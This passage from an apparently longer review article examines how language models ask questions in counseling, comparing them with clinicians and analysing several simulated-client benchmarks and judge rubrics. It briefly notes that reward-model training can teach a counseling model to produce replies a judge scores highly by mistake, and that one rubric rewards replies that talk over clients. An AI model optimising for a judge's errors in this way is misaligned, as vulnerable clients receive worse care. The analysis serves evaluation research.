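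Agreement also varied a lot by move. It was 0.710 for inquiry and 0.652 for shared understanding, but 0.335 for challenge and 0.185 for supporting change. Inquiry had the highest agreement of the ten labels, so the finding about questions is based on a better-measured label than findings about whether models challenge or encourage clients enough, which use some of the labels with the lowest agreement.

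A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labeled the rest of the material. It classified every turn five times, and a majority vote decided the label. Its mean agreement with the psychologists on the human transcripts was 0.644, slightly above the psychologists' agreement with one another. Its mean agreement with them was 0.761 for inquiry alone.

### Continuing a clinician's session and leading one

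The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra from OpenAI and GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, in two settings. In the fixed-history setting, each model wrote four versions of every therapist turn in the real sessions, and its replies never entered the conversation. In the model-led setting, GPT-5.2 played the client, following one of 40 invented profiles that the team built around the topics of the human sessions.

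The August version of the paper used a GLM model as its classifier, and the October version uses a DeepSeek model. The first row below comes from the October version and the others from the August version. The model figures are averages over the three models without steering, and a turn with two labels counts in two rows.

| Share of therapist turns | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading sessions |
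|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry (October) | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Inquiry (August) | 18.8% | 59.8% | 38.7% |
| Shared understanding | 52.7% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Interpretation | 4.2% | 5.2% | 17.1% |
| Challenge | 3.9% | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| Supporting change | 4.5% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Action planning | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Psychoeducation | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Skill building | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

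In both versions, models ask far more than clinicians when they continue a clinician's session. When they lead, they ask less than that but still more than clinicians. The size of the gap depends on the classifier, which put clinicians' inquiry share at 18.8% in August and 27.4% in October. When the team reran the October classifier on 3,573 turns, its inquiry share varied by less than a tenth of a point between runs. The classifier is consistent, but the reruns don't show whether it correctly separates inquiries from other kinds of questions.

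The classifier's instructions also differ from the manual that the psychologists used. Under the manual, a turn is not inquiry merely because it is a question, and questions about a client's motivation count as supporting change. Under the classifier's instructions, questions count as inquiry by default, with a few exceptions, and a question alone never counts as supporting change. The classifier's high agreement with the psychologists on inquiry suggests that they often coded this way in practice. Still, the classifier's rule moves some questions into inquiry for both clinicians and models, and more for whoever asks more questions.

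In one exchange that illustrates the pattern, a client says that their marriage has ended and that they feel very low and anxious. The human therapist suggests focusing on the depression first and asks if that sounds all right. Of 16 replies that models wrote at the same point, 14 only asked for information, such as how long ago the divorce happened or what had been hardest about it. These are sensible questions that many supervisors would accept. The therapist also ended with a question, but used it to agree on a direction rather than to collect more detail. Counting question marks would miss this difference.

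#### Why inquiry falls when the model leads

When the team removed the history of the human session, GPT 5.6 Terra's inquiry rate fell by about 35%, and the rate for the three models together fell from 64.4% to 46.0%. Baldo and colleagues attribute this drop to what they call context anchoring, in which a model that reads a clinician's session continues the strategy it finds there. Therapists tend to repeat their previous move, so a session contains runs of the same move for the model to continue.

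Anchoring explains some of the table well, but it explains inquiry poorly. Clinicians ask less than models do, so a model that copied them should have asked less with the human history than without it, but the models asked more.

The fixed history may be the cause. When a model asks a question in that setting, it gets no answer, and the conversation it reads on the next turn omits the question. It still lacks the information, so it may ask again. A model that leads the session gets answers and can move on to interpreting, encouraging and planning, all of which became more common in that setting. Scholich and colleagues' scripted client may have led their therapists to ask more questions for the same reason. Comparing the first few turns in both settings, before unanswered questions accumulate, could test whether the fixed history is responsible.

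#### Why models continue exercises but don't start them

Anchoring is clearer in skill building. When models continued human sessions, skill building made up 10.0% of their turns, against 9.4% of the clinicians' turns. When models led, they did almost none. An exercise such as a role-play or a breathing practice runs over many turns, and each one counts as skill building. Once a therapist has begun an exercise, the obvious next turn is its next step. A model leading from the start has no such cue and asks a question instead.

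In another session, a client who has been putting off setting pay rates agrees to return to the problem. The therapist explores the client's fear by having them picture the deadline arriving and the new rates announced, which gives them practice in facing it. Most of the models' replies explore the same fear without that practice, by asking what the worst outcome would be or what goes through the client's head when they think about it.

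The instructions may have contributed, because they limited the model to two sentences a turn and told it to do one thing at a time, which leaves little room to set up an exercise. Models still proposed homework, though. In one session that GLM led, it returned to concrete plans five times between 53% and 69% of the way through: ten minutes of sketching, a time to do it, a doctor's appointment, the day to call, and then a summary of it all. In the human sessions that the team examined, therapists left longer gaps between plans.

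### Making the model choose a move first

The team then tried to bring the models closer to the clinicians. It turned each move, along with "no defined move", into a tool, a function the model can call while it prepares a reply. The model had to call at least one tool before every turn. Each tool's description explained when to use the move and when to choose a different one. The description for shared understanding included a simple test of whether the client could have said the same thing about themselves. Each call also required the model to fill in a short text field, such as a summary of what it was about to reflect, and returned brief advice on writing the turn. For inquiry, the advice was to ask one useful question tied to a specific moment, rather than several at once.

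The team measured the effect by averaging, across all moves, the gap between the model's share and the clinicians' share. A lower average means the model's mix of moves is closer to the clinicians'. The team also tried putting the same descriptions in the model's written instructions, with no tools to call.

| Mean deviation from clinicians, in percentage points | No steering | Moves listed in the instructions | Moves as tools |
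|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The tools cut the average deviation by 47%, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT's deviation fell by about three quarters and Sonnet's by about a fifth, and GPT accounted for nearly two thirds of the total improvement. The list in the instructions barely helped any model except GPT, and it helped GPT much less than the tools did.

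Baldo and colleagues conclude that having a model choose its moves explicitly works better than describing the same moves in its instructions. This is plausible, because a required tool call makes the model choose a move before it writes anything, whereas it can read a list of ten moves and still reply as usual. However, the tool version also made the model consult the descriptions afresh at every turn, write down what it intended, and read extra advice. The experiment can't separate these effects. One way to separate them would be to have the model name its move in plain text before replying, without tools or returned advice.

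Chiu and colleagues had changed GPT-4's behavior substantially with a single sentence, so instructions can have a large effect. They told the model what to do more of, whereas a catalogue of ten moves gives no guidance on how often to use each.

The team also checked whether the model picked the same move as the clinician at the same point. They sampled four replies from the model for each turn and counted a success if at least one matched the move that most of the psychologists had assigned to the real turn. The success rate rose from 53% without the tools to 62% with them. It rose from 65% to 72% when matching any one psychologist's label was enough. The paper highlights these gains of seven to nine points.

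The test is generous because it allows four attempts per turn. The August classifier labeled more than half of clinicians' turns as showing shared understanding, so a program that only reflected might have matched them about half the time on its first attempt. The tools also left most of the gap in questioning. In the August figures, they lowered inquiry on the human sessions from 59.8% to 48.0%, compared with 18.8% for clinicians. In sessions that the models led, inquiry fell from 38.7% to 33.8%, and skill building rose only from 0.5% to 3.1%.

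### When the counselor only says "I see"

Minimal responses let the client keep talking. Designers of counseling systems have paid them little attention, perhaps because their effect is not obvious. Qi counts both bare acknowledgments, such as "uh-huh", and short empathic or reflective remarks, such as "that sounds difficult", which add a little feeling but no question or new topic.

To find out how common they are, Qi searched seven collections of counseling dialogues in Chinese, Japanese and English for counselor utterances of at most 15 characters (ten words in English). The client's next utterance had to reach a minimum length, as a sign that the client had gone on talking. Qi then removed questions, advice, greetings and thanks by keyword and used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the remaining utterances in context. Qi checked random samples by hand and agreed with more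 than 94% of the labels in every category.

| Collection | Source | Counselor utterances | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI (English) | Transcripts of spoken sessions | 4,859 | 20.7% |
| KokoroChat (Japanese) | Typed role-plays by trained counselors | 237,735 | 4.8% |
| PsyDial-D4 (Chinese) | Typed online counseling | 90,031 | 4.0% |
| Four collections written by language models | Synthetic text | 911,276 | below 0.01% |

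The four synthetic collections contain many questions but just 74 minimal responses among more than 900,000 counselor utterances. In two Chinese collections, CPsyCounD and PsyDTCorpus, 43.9% and 67.4% of counselor utterances end with a question mark. Qi describes a common pattern in which the counselor expresses empathy and then asks something. Fine-tuning a model on such dialogues teaches it to end a reply with a question whether or not the client has finished.

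This could help explain why counseling models differ from general assistants. Ordinary assistant training probably favors answering over asking, while synthetic counseling dialogues encourage the opposite. Qi does not report how often human counselors' utterances end in a question mark, so it is unclear how much higher the rate is in synthetic dialogues. This explanation also can't account for the results in *Move by Move*, because the three models in that paper are general-purpose.

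#### The test at 883 moments

Qi then picked moments where a human counselor had given a minimal response, and had two small models confirm that the response was appropriate. This left 284 moments in Chinese, 300 in Japanese and 299 in English. Each tested model read the conversation up to that point and wrote the next counselor turn, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to prefer a brief acknowledgment while the client was still describing feelings or experiences.

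| Model | Language | Minimal responses, plain request | Minimal responses, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chinese | 0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Japanese | 0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow | Japanese | 2.7% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 | English | 0% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.4 can give minimal responses but does not by default. It gave none in 584 attempts with the plain request, and its replies in Chinese averaged 132 characters, compared with 5 for the human counselors. With one added instruction, it wrote about 9 characters and nearly always acknowledged and stopped.

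Qi concludes that strong models still have trouble telling when a minimal response is appropriate. The test cannot quite show that, because a minimal response was the right answer every time, so a program that always replied "mm-hm" would score 100%. To learn whether GPT-5.4 can tell when a minimal response is appropriate once instructed, Qi would need to include moments where the counselor rightly asked a question and count how often the instructed model gave a minimal response there too.

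The models trained specifically for counseling received only the plain request. Two trained on synthetic dialogues, SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, gave minimal responses at 0% and 0.35% of the Chinese moments. Qi retrained two others on human conversations after removing every conversation that contributed a test moment. The Japanese model reached 82.7% and the Chinese model only 12.7%, although minimal responses are about equally common in their training conversations. Human data seems to help, but something else must account for the difference between these two models.

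### A rubric that penalizes listening

Two model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored every reply, partly with a published rubric for counseling replies. The rubric rates comprehensiveness from 0 to 2, professionalism and authenticity from 0 to 3 each, and safety from 0 to 1, then averages the four, so the highest possible score is 2.25. The judges also rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, from 0 to 5.

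| Replies | Quality, out of 2.25 | Risk of interrupting, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese: GPT-5.4, plain request | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| Chinese: GPT-5.4, instructed | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Chinese: human counselors | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4, plain request | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4, instructed | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Japanese: human counselors | 0.52 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.4's long replies in Chinese received almost the maximum score for quality. When the model did what the human counselors had done, its score fell to about their 0.46. Over half of the counselors' score came from safety alone, because replies like "mm-hm" are harmless. The counselors scored 0.10 out of 2 on comprehensiveness.

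Across all the models and languages, quality rose with interruption (r = 0.89) and fell as minimal responses became more common (r = −0.86). The direction of these correlations matters more than their exact size, because they come from only 17 combinations of model, prompt and language, and the judges scored all the replies to each moment side by side.

When Qi asked the same two judge models about interruption, they rated the long replies as the intrusive ones, so they seem to have identified the situation correctly. The fault lies mainly in the rubric, which awards points for comprehensiveness when the counselor should hardly speak. A developer who tunes a counseling model to this rubric will train it to talk over its clients. Model judges have other weaknesses, but a more accurate judge would not fix this one.

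### Do models ask too much?

Baldo and colleagues write that models "drastically over-use probing", but they also say that their comparison is descriptive and sets no norm for good therapy. "Over-use" can therefore only mean that models probe more than the clinicians in the study's transcripts did, so the claim depends heavily on those clinicians' sessions.

The 19 human transcripts all come from CBT or closely related therapies, and the collection they were drawn from includes demonstrations for training therapists. The team dropped transcripts that illustrated their therapy poorly. In the small set of textbook sessions that remains, a therapist is more likely to run an exercise or explain a method than in an ordinary hour of counseling, which leaves fewer turns for questions. The motivational interviewing videos that Chiu and colleagues coded give a very different baseline, with therapists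 asking about clients' experiences in roughly 44% of their turns. The 46.0% figure for models that led their own sessions would look unremarkable by comparison.

The human sessions were also spoken, while the models typed, and speech is full of short acknowledgments. Under the coding manual, even "mm-hm" counts as shared understanding if it shows that the therapist is following, and every such turn lowers the share of turns that are inquiries. If the clinicians acknowledged as often as the counselors in AnnoMI, at 20.7% of their turns, removing those turns would raise their inquiry rate from 27.4% to about 35%. Bare acknowledgments would have to make up 40% of the clinicians' turns for their rate to reach the models' 46.0% this way, and 57% for it to reach 64.4%.

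The instructions to the models probably matter more. The team told each model to ask a question, reflect or propose a focus, and never to combine these in one turn. It also told the models to "dig into specifics" and that a single question with no preamble was a valid turn. A model that would otherwise have reflected and then asked a question had to choose one, and it may have chosen the question. Teferra and colleagues' older model, which had no such rule, tended to empathize and reflect first. The team also told the simulated client to write at most two sentences, often just a few words, and short replies invite questions. These conditions are realistic for a chat service, but the team did not vary them, so the high rates may come partly from the models and partly from the set-up.

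Label errors are a smaller concern. The psychologists agreed on inquiry better than on any other move, and mislabeling could not plausibly produce the 37-point gap that appears when models continue a clinician's session. Label errors could more easily affect the 19-point gap in model-led sessions, because agreement was lower there and the choice of classifier alone changed the clinicians' figure by almost nine points.

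Qi's result shows that models speak when a counselor would have stayed nearly silent, but not what they say. GPT-5.4's 132 characters may include a question, comfort, a summary or advice, but Qi did not count these. The human score is 100% by construction, because Qi selected moments when the counselor had been brief. Without a second counselor's replies to the same moments, it is unclear how far a model's score falls below ordinary practice. Even so, a rate of zero in 584 attempts is hard to explain by differences in style. The finding matters more for speech than for text. In the typed conversations, only about one counselor turn in 20 to 25 was a minimal response, so a text chatbot that never gives one departs from human practice in that share of its turns.

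Neither study measured whether clients were better off, but there is some evidence that exploration helps them talk. In *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used language models to score therapists and clients in real sessions and found that clients disclosed more when therapists explored more. Talkative clients may draw out more exploration, so this does not prove that the questions caused the disclosure. But the finding is evidence against treating a high inquiry rate as a fault in itself.

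One of the human sessions in *Move by Move* illustrates the same point. A little before the middle, the therapist suggests that the client call a friend the next time they feel alone on a weekend. The next 55 or so turns are mostly inquiry, with no further plan. Near the end, seemingly in answer to a question, the client says that they have had thoughts of ending their life, usually about once a month and on a weekend. The therapist returns to planning only after that, and asks what the client will do when the thoughts come back.

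## Benchmarks with simulated clients

In a benchmark with simulated clients, the model conducts a whole session, the client answers its questions, and a judge scores the session. Most of these benchmarks include questioning in a general quality rating rather than scoring it separately.

### From profile to score

These benchmarks start with client profiles. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) created fictional ones by drawing traits such as personality, profession and symptom severity from a large pool, then having GPT-5 write a four-paragraph life story to fit them. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 1,500 published Chinese counseling cases and kept 500.

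The developers then write instructions for the language model that plays the client. Besides the profile, these contain rules about how to talk, which determine how much is left for the counselor to find out. The CARE-Bench client keeps each reply under 50 words, avoids sharing much at once and does not ask for help unprompted. Ten psychologists also chatted with the clients and wrote an average of five guiding principles for each. For example, one distrustful client rebuffs suggestions at first and shows helplessness only later. The system checks each draft reply against the principles and rewrites it if it breaks one.

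The model being tested gets a short instruction to act as a counselor, and the two models exchange messages up to a set session length. MindEval also gives the counselor a summary of the client's background and symptoms, so it doesn't need to ask for some of what a clinician would learn in a first interview. Session lengths are hard to compare because MindEval counts both speakers' turns. The model replies about ten times in MindEval's 20-turn session, compared with 44 times in the longest sessions described below.

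A model judge then uses a rubric to evaluate the transcripts, either scoring each session separately or picking the better of two. Clinicians score some of the same sessions, and the researchers measure how closely the judge agrees with them. This tests the judge, but separate studies are needed to test whether the simulated client behaves like a person.

### PsychePass, a scripted test

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHEPASS*, argue that free conversations with simulated clients wander and seldom reach the difficult moments that reveal a counselor's skill, so they scripted the client. They had language models write more than 10,000 client profiles based on anonymized data from YiSum, a Chinese online counseling platform, and kept 100. Most of the clients are students aged 13 to 17. One is a 14-year-old perfectionist who keeps forgetting to thank classmates who help her and then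 blames herself.

ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro plays every client. Its instructions change at each turn, following a five-phase, 40-turn script. In the published example, the client spends turns 1 to 5 settling in, 6 to 10 noticing a pattern, 11 to 25 on the central conflict and past trauma, 26 to 35 on new behavior, and 36 to 40 reviewing and ending.

At set points the client says something that tests a particular skill. A client who wishes they could talk to their dead father gives the model a chance to use the "empty chair" exercise, in which the client speaks to an absent person as if that person were in the room. A reference to an earlier conflict with a brother tests memory, and a remark about stockpiling pills tests crisis handling. Nine of the twelve skills are tested this way. The other three, empathy, engagement and variety of wording, are assessed over the whole session.

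Of the nine, Progression comes closest to measuring proactive questioning. Chen and colleagues added four empty turns, for a total of 44. These come after a phase has clearly ended, when the script gives the client nothing to say that would drive the conversation, so they show whether the model moves on by itself. Suppose the client says they finally understand why they get angry. A reactive counselor might congratulate them and wait, while a proactive one might ask, "Where is that likely to come up this week?" A counselor could also lead by proposing an exercise or naming the next topic, so Progression measures whether a model leads, not specifically whether it asks questions.

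#### Turning comparisons into ratings

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, reads two models' sessions with the same client and decides which model did better on each skill or calls a tie. Comparing every pair of the twelve models would take 66 pairings. Chen and colleagues instead used a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs models with similar records in each round and needed only 24 pairings over four rounds. For each pairing, the judge compared sessions with 100 clients, twice per client with the order of the sessions swapped. This produced 4,800 comparisons and 57,600 verdicts on individual skills.

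A statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the verdicts into ratings like those of chess players. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

All ratings start at 100, and a program adjusts them until the predicted chances of winning fit the verdicts as well as possible. On Progression, GPT-5.2 is rated 191 and PsyLLM, a model specialized for counseling, is rated 73. With this difference of 118, GPT-5.2's predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−118/400)), or about 66%. Its predicted chance against Claude Opus 4.5, which is rated 165, is about 54%.

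| Model | Type | Overall | Progression | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 143 | 191 | 131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 138 | 163 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 134 | 165 | 144 |
| Qwen3-235B | General | 126 | 135 | 153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 104 | 93 | 98 |
| PsyLLM | Counseling | 90 | 73 | 139 |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counseling | 89 | 80 | 86 |
| EmoLLM 3.0 | Counseling | 44 | 26 | 10 |

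PsyLLM is rated higher than GPT-5.2 for empathy but far lower for Progression, which fits the pattern of reactive answering. GPT-5.2's highest skill rating was 208 for Suggestion, the quality of its practical advice, so some of its lead on Progression may come from proposing next steps rather than asking about them.

The gaps between ratings are harder to trust than the order. The overall ratings run from 143 to 44, which by the formula gives the best model only a 64% chance of beating the worst. Yet the leaderboard lists a win rate of 82.3% for GPT-5.2, which mostly faced strong opponents and would need a lead of about 267 points over them to win that often. The gaps may be too small because the program stopped before the ratings had spread out fully.

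In one published comparison, the client scores potential partners on a spreadsheet and finds that nobody qualifies. One model asked how never finding anyone would affect her mood. The other asked whether her harshness toward herself and her high standards for others might be connected. Both replies end in a question, and the judge chose the second because it linked two things the client had treated as separate. The coders in *Move by Move* might have labeled the second reply an interpretation.

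#### Agreement with counselors

Model judges tend to favor the session they read first. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, the first session won 56.8% of comparisons and the second won 37.5%, with the rest tied. They had already shown each pair in both orders, which stops the bias from favoring a particular model, but the judge's verdicts on close matches still change with the order. They then cut the sessions into stages and alternated them, so the judge read A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. With this change, the split was 47.4% to 46.0%.

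Two counselors, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience, judged 30 of the matchups on four randomly chosen skills each. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| Matchup | Judge and counselor 1 | Judge and counselor 2 | The two counselors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-six model against bottom-six model | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two bottom-six models | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Two top-six models | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

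The judge agreed with the counselors almost perfectly when the difference between two models was obvious, but its agreement fell to about 0.57 when both models were strong. Chen and colleagues point out that the counselors also agreed least with each other on these cases. But their agreement was still 0.85, so the difficulty of the cases explains only part of the drop, and the counselors seem to have noticed something that the judge missed. The ranking is therefore least reliable at the top, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are within nine points of one another.

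#### Training on the verdicts

The team also used the verdicts to train a reward model to predict which of two replies the judge would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust Qwen3-8B, a small open model, toward replies that the reward model scored higher. With 100 new clients, the trained version beat the original in 59.5% of comparisons, lost 26.0% and tied 14.5%. (The paper's introduction gives the ratio of wins to losses as 62 to 25.) It improved on nine skills, including Progression. On empathy it won 82% of comparisons, against 31% for the original.

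The trained model got worse at crisis handling, suggestions and ethics. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training having made the model less inclined to give direct advice, and they still consider it effective for therapy. Their view is easier to accept for suggestions than for crises, because a client who is stockpiling pills needs direct questions and a safety plan. The reward came from the judge's own preferences, so the gains show that the model learned to produce responses this judge scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake.

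#### What a client-led session can't test

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated client mostly controls the conversation, whereas therapists often guide real sessions. The script limits what a good question can achieve. If a model asks a well-timed question at turn 12, the client's reply still has to fit the theme set for turn 13. The client also enters the next phase on schedule, even if the counselor has done little to get them there. The benchmark tests leadership mainly in the four empty turns, which make up 9% of the session. Chen and colleagues suggest a future version with a passive client, which would make the model lead throughout.

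The tournament also has no human baseline. The team left out human counselors because short, text-only sessions would put them at an unfair disadvantage, and because no one could conduct enough conversations for a valid rating. A Progression rating of 191 therefore means that, in the judge's assessment, GPT-5.2 led better than eleven other models. The rating doesn't show whether the model led as well as a counselor would, or whether it moved clients on too soon.

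### Benchmarks with a questioning score

#### CARE-Bench

CARE-Bench tested six models with its 500 clients, and GPT-4o scored the transcripts. One of the benchmark's scales, the revised Counselor Competencies Scale, has a category called Probing Techniques. Its two items cover brief encouragement, such as "Hmm" or "Tell me more about...", and the appropriate use of open and closed questions, such as avoiding two questions at once. A score of 4 out of 5 means the counselor meets expectations.

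| Model | Type | Probing Techniques | Change Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 4.07 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | General | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 4.01 | 3.39 |
| MeChat | Counseling | 3.94 | 2.94 |
| CPsyCounX | Counseling | 3.91 | 3.15 |

Five of the six models score within 0.16 points of one another on probing, at about the level that meets expectations. Two psychologists who scored 100 of the dialogues gave the models a similar average, 4.01 compared with GPT-4o's 4.10. These scores seem to conflict with the complaint by therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study that chatbots of the same period asked too few questions. The scale may explain the difference. Its question item rates whether a counselor uses questions properly, and a judge can easily take that to mean whether the questions are well formed. A model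 that asked three well-formed open questions and then lectured could still score well, and a high score on the other item, which covers brief encouragement, could make up for weak questions.

Change Facilitation covers more of what makes questioning proactive. Its three items are challenging the client's inconsistencies, setting goals together and keeping the session focused on those goals. The models scored lowest on this measure. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first item, because most models avoided confrontation when a client was contradictory or evasive. CBT therapists often challenge inconsistencies by asking questions, so the low scores suggest that these models avoided questions that test a belief.

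Psychologists who read the low-scoring transcripts also found problems with timing. When clients low in conscientiousness expressed hesitation and a sense of futility, the models pushed tasks on them too early. With children under 12, the models tried to reason about beliefs when the child needed emotional support. A score for how well-formed the questions are would not capture either problem.

#### CounselTraj

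*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) shows how a questioning score can depend on the test. Qi and Inaba used role-plays by trained counselors to teach a model to plan a session as a sequence of acts, such as open question, reflection or suggestion. They used these plans to expand short synthetic dialogues into long ones, then trained a counseling model, CounselTrajLM, on 10,964 of the expanded dialogues and compared it with nine other Chinese counseling models.

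In the first part of the comparison, a fixed-history test, each model wrote the next reply at 1,278 points in dialogues from professional books. In the second, each model held sessions of up to 40 utterances with 100 simulated clients. Two model judges scored both parts from 1 to 5. The table compares CounselTrajLM with its closest rival.

| Test | What the judges scored | CounselTrajLM | SoulChat2.0 |
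|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply | Open-ended questioning | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| Next reply | Guided questioning | 2.89 | 3.13 |
| Next reply | Encouraging self-exploration | 3.19 | 3.36 |
| Next reply | Average of eight skills | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| Full session | Exploration and intervention | 4.52 | 3.49 |
| Full session | Coherence and progress | 4.63 | 3.79 |
| Full session | Average of six qualities | 4.70 | 3.82 |

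CounselTrajLM trailed on all three question-related skills when the judges read single replies, but led by a wide margin when they read whole sessions. Training data probably explains part of this difference, since SoulChat2.0's developers also built PsyDTCorpus, one of the question-heavy collections mentioned earlier. In single replies, a model that nearly always asks something will score higher on open-ended questioning than one that sometimes only reflects.

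The session results don't show which model asks better questions, because the session test has no separate score for questioning. CounselTrajLM may ask fewer questions and time them better, or the judges may have rewarded its coherence and overlooked its questions. No clinicians checked the judges' ratings of the models.

CounselTrajLM averaged 4.77 out of 5 for safety and boundaries, but a general score like this can hide gaps in how a model asks about risk, as one published session shows. A student who dreads exams calls themselves useless and says they only cause their parents trouble. CounselTrajLM asks directly whether the student has thought of self-harm or of not wanting to live. The student says yes, and describes wanting to cut their arm because the pain briefly stops the feeling of suffocation. This good proactive question brings out something the student had not volunteered. But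 the model then gives safety advice and moves on, without asking whether the student has already cut, how often the urge comes or what they have within reach. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask that kind of follow-up question.

### Benchmarks that fold questioning into other scores

Sword Health, the company behind *Move by Move*, made MindEval and tested only general models with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored whole sessions from 1 to 6 on each of five qualities. The one closest to questioning, Assessment and Response, covers whether the model understands the client and adapts to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, also received the highest score on this quality, 3.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall average of the twelve models, 3.83.

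Comments from the psychologists who annotated sessions suggest that some of this came from missing questions, though the benchmark's scores don't show how much. One wrote that the model produced all the solutions "without eliciting ideas from the patient first". Another objected when a model gave four options to a client with severe depression and little energy. The models averaged more than ten sentences per reply, and the average score rose when Pombal and colleagues held them to fewer than four. Doubling the session to 40 turns lowered scores.

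The scores alone can't support Pombal and colleagues' conclusion that even leading models are probably unsuitable for mental health use, because no human therapist took the test. *Inside MindEval*, by Pombal, describes the rubric's top marks as rare by design, since even good therapists seldom meet every standard. Without a human score, we can't tell whether 3.83 is well below an ordinary therapist's result or close to it. The benchmark also leaves out clients at immediate risk of self-harm, so it can't show whether a model asks about suicide when it should.

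Four psychologists annotated 60 sessions to check the judge. When two models had worked with the same client, the judge agreed 67% of the time with the psychologists' average about which model did better. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the judge but less so about the scores, since random guesses would agree about half the time.

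*PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the format to between six and ten sessions per client. GPT-5 wrote the therapy dialogues from 369 case reports in Chinese journals, with an average of 1.8 sessions for assessment before treatment began. Proactive questions matter most during assessment, and a single session leaves little time for it.

The 18 measures in PsychEval include a CBT scale that covers Socratic questioning and the MITI, the motivational interviewing code described earlier. PsychEval reduces each to a single score, which hides the MITI's separate counts of questions and reflections. In the January 2026 version, the judge scored collections of written dialogues rather than models acting as counselors. PsychEval's dialogues scored 9.19 on the CBT scale, compared with 1.30 to 4.47 for the other collections. This shows that GPT-5 can write therapy dialogues that a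 model judge rates highly when it has a case report, a treatment plan and a list of skills to work from. Because GPT-5 also wrote the client's answers, the scores do not show what it would ask an independent client.

*Ψ-Arena* (2025) is an earlier benchmark from a team that overlaps with the PsychePass team. According to Chen and colleagues, its simulated client is told to follow the stages of counseling, but nothing enforces this, and the judge scores each session separately instead of comparing two. They argue that separate scores tend to bunch together, as the probing scores in CARE-Bench did. The Ψ-Arena team also used the evaluation feedback to revise a model's replies through its prompt, without further training.

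### Why specialized models win some tests and lose others

In PsychePass, all six general models ranked above all six counseling models. Results on other tests are more mixed. The clearest example is CPsyCounX, a Chinese counseling model also released as EmoLLM 3.0. It came last in PsychePass, with 26 on Progression, and last of the ten models in CounselTraj's sessions, but in CARE-Bench it scored higher than GPT-4o on empathy, 1.68 to 1.59 on a scale from −3 to 3.

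The results differ partly because the tests measure different skills. Chen and colleagues argue that counseling models looked competitive in earlier studies because those studies tested narrow skills, such as empathy, that the models had been trained for. PsychePass also tests memory, varied wording, crisis handling and progress through the phases. PsyLLM's ratings support the argument, since it scored higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy but far lower on most other skills.

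The length of training dialogues probably matters too. In Qi and Inaba's comparison of datasets used to train counseling models, dialogues averaged about 8 exchanges in CPsyCounD, which CPsyCounX's developers created, and about 18 in PsyDTCorpus, which SoulChat2.0's developers created. Human counseling sessions averaged 35 to 38. A model trained on 8-exchange dialogues has seen few examples of what to do at turn 30, after the first problem has been explored and the client has fallen silent. SoulChat2.0 scored 80 on Progression, well above CPsyCounX, but the two models also differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

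The counseling and general models also differ in size, which the benchmarks seldom control for. The counseling models tend to be small, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) where the sizes are given. Qwen3-235B, the fourth-ranked general model, has 235 billion. When a much larger model wins, the result is weak evidence about whether counseling training helps. CPsyCounX was level with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, on the therapeutic relationship in CARE-Bench, slightly ahead on empathy and slightly behind on probing.

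PsychePass's training experiment is the fairest comparison in these benchmarks because the model was the same size and began with the same knowledge before and after training. Counseling training improved nine skills, including Progression, and worsened three. A similar test of questioning would train one copy of a base model on short synthetic dialogues and another on full-length human sessions, then give both the same passive clients.

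## Intake interviews with a known answer

Most of the counseling benchmarks described so far rely on a judge to rate sessions. Intake interviews can be tested more directly because their main purpose is to gather information. Information recovery is the number of planted facts that the questions uncover, so it doesn't depend on whether a judge likes long or warm replies.

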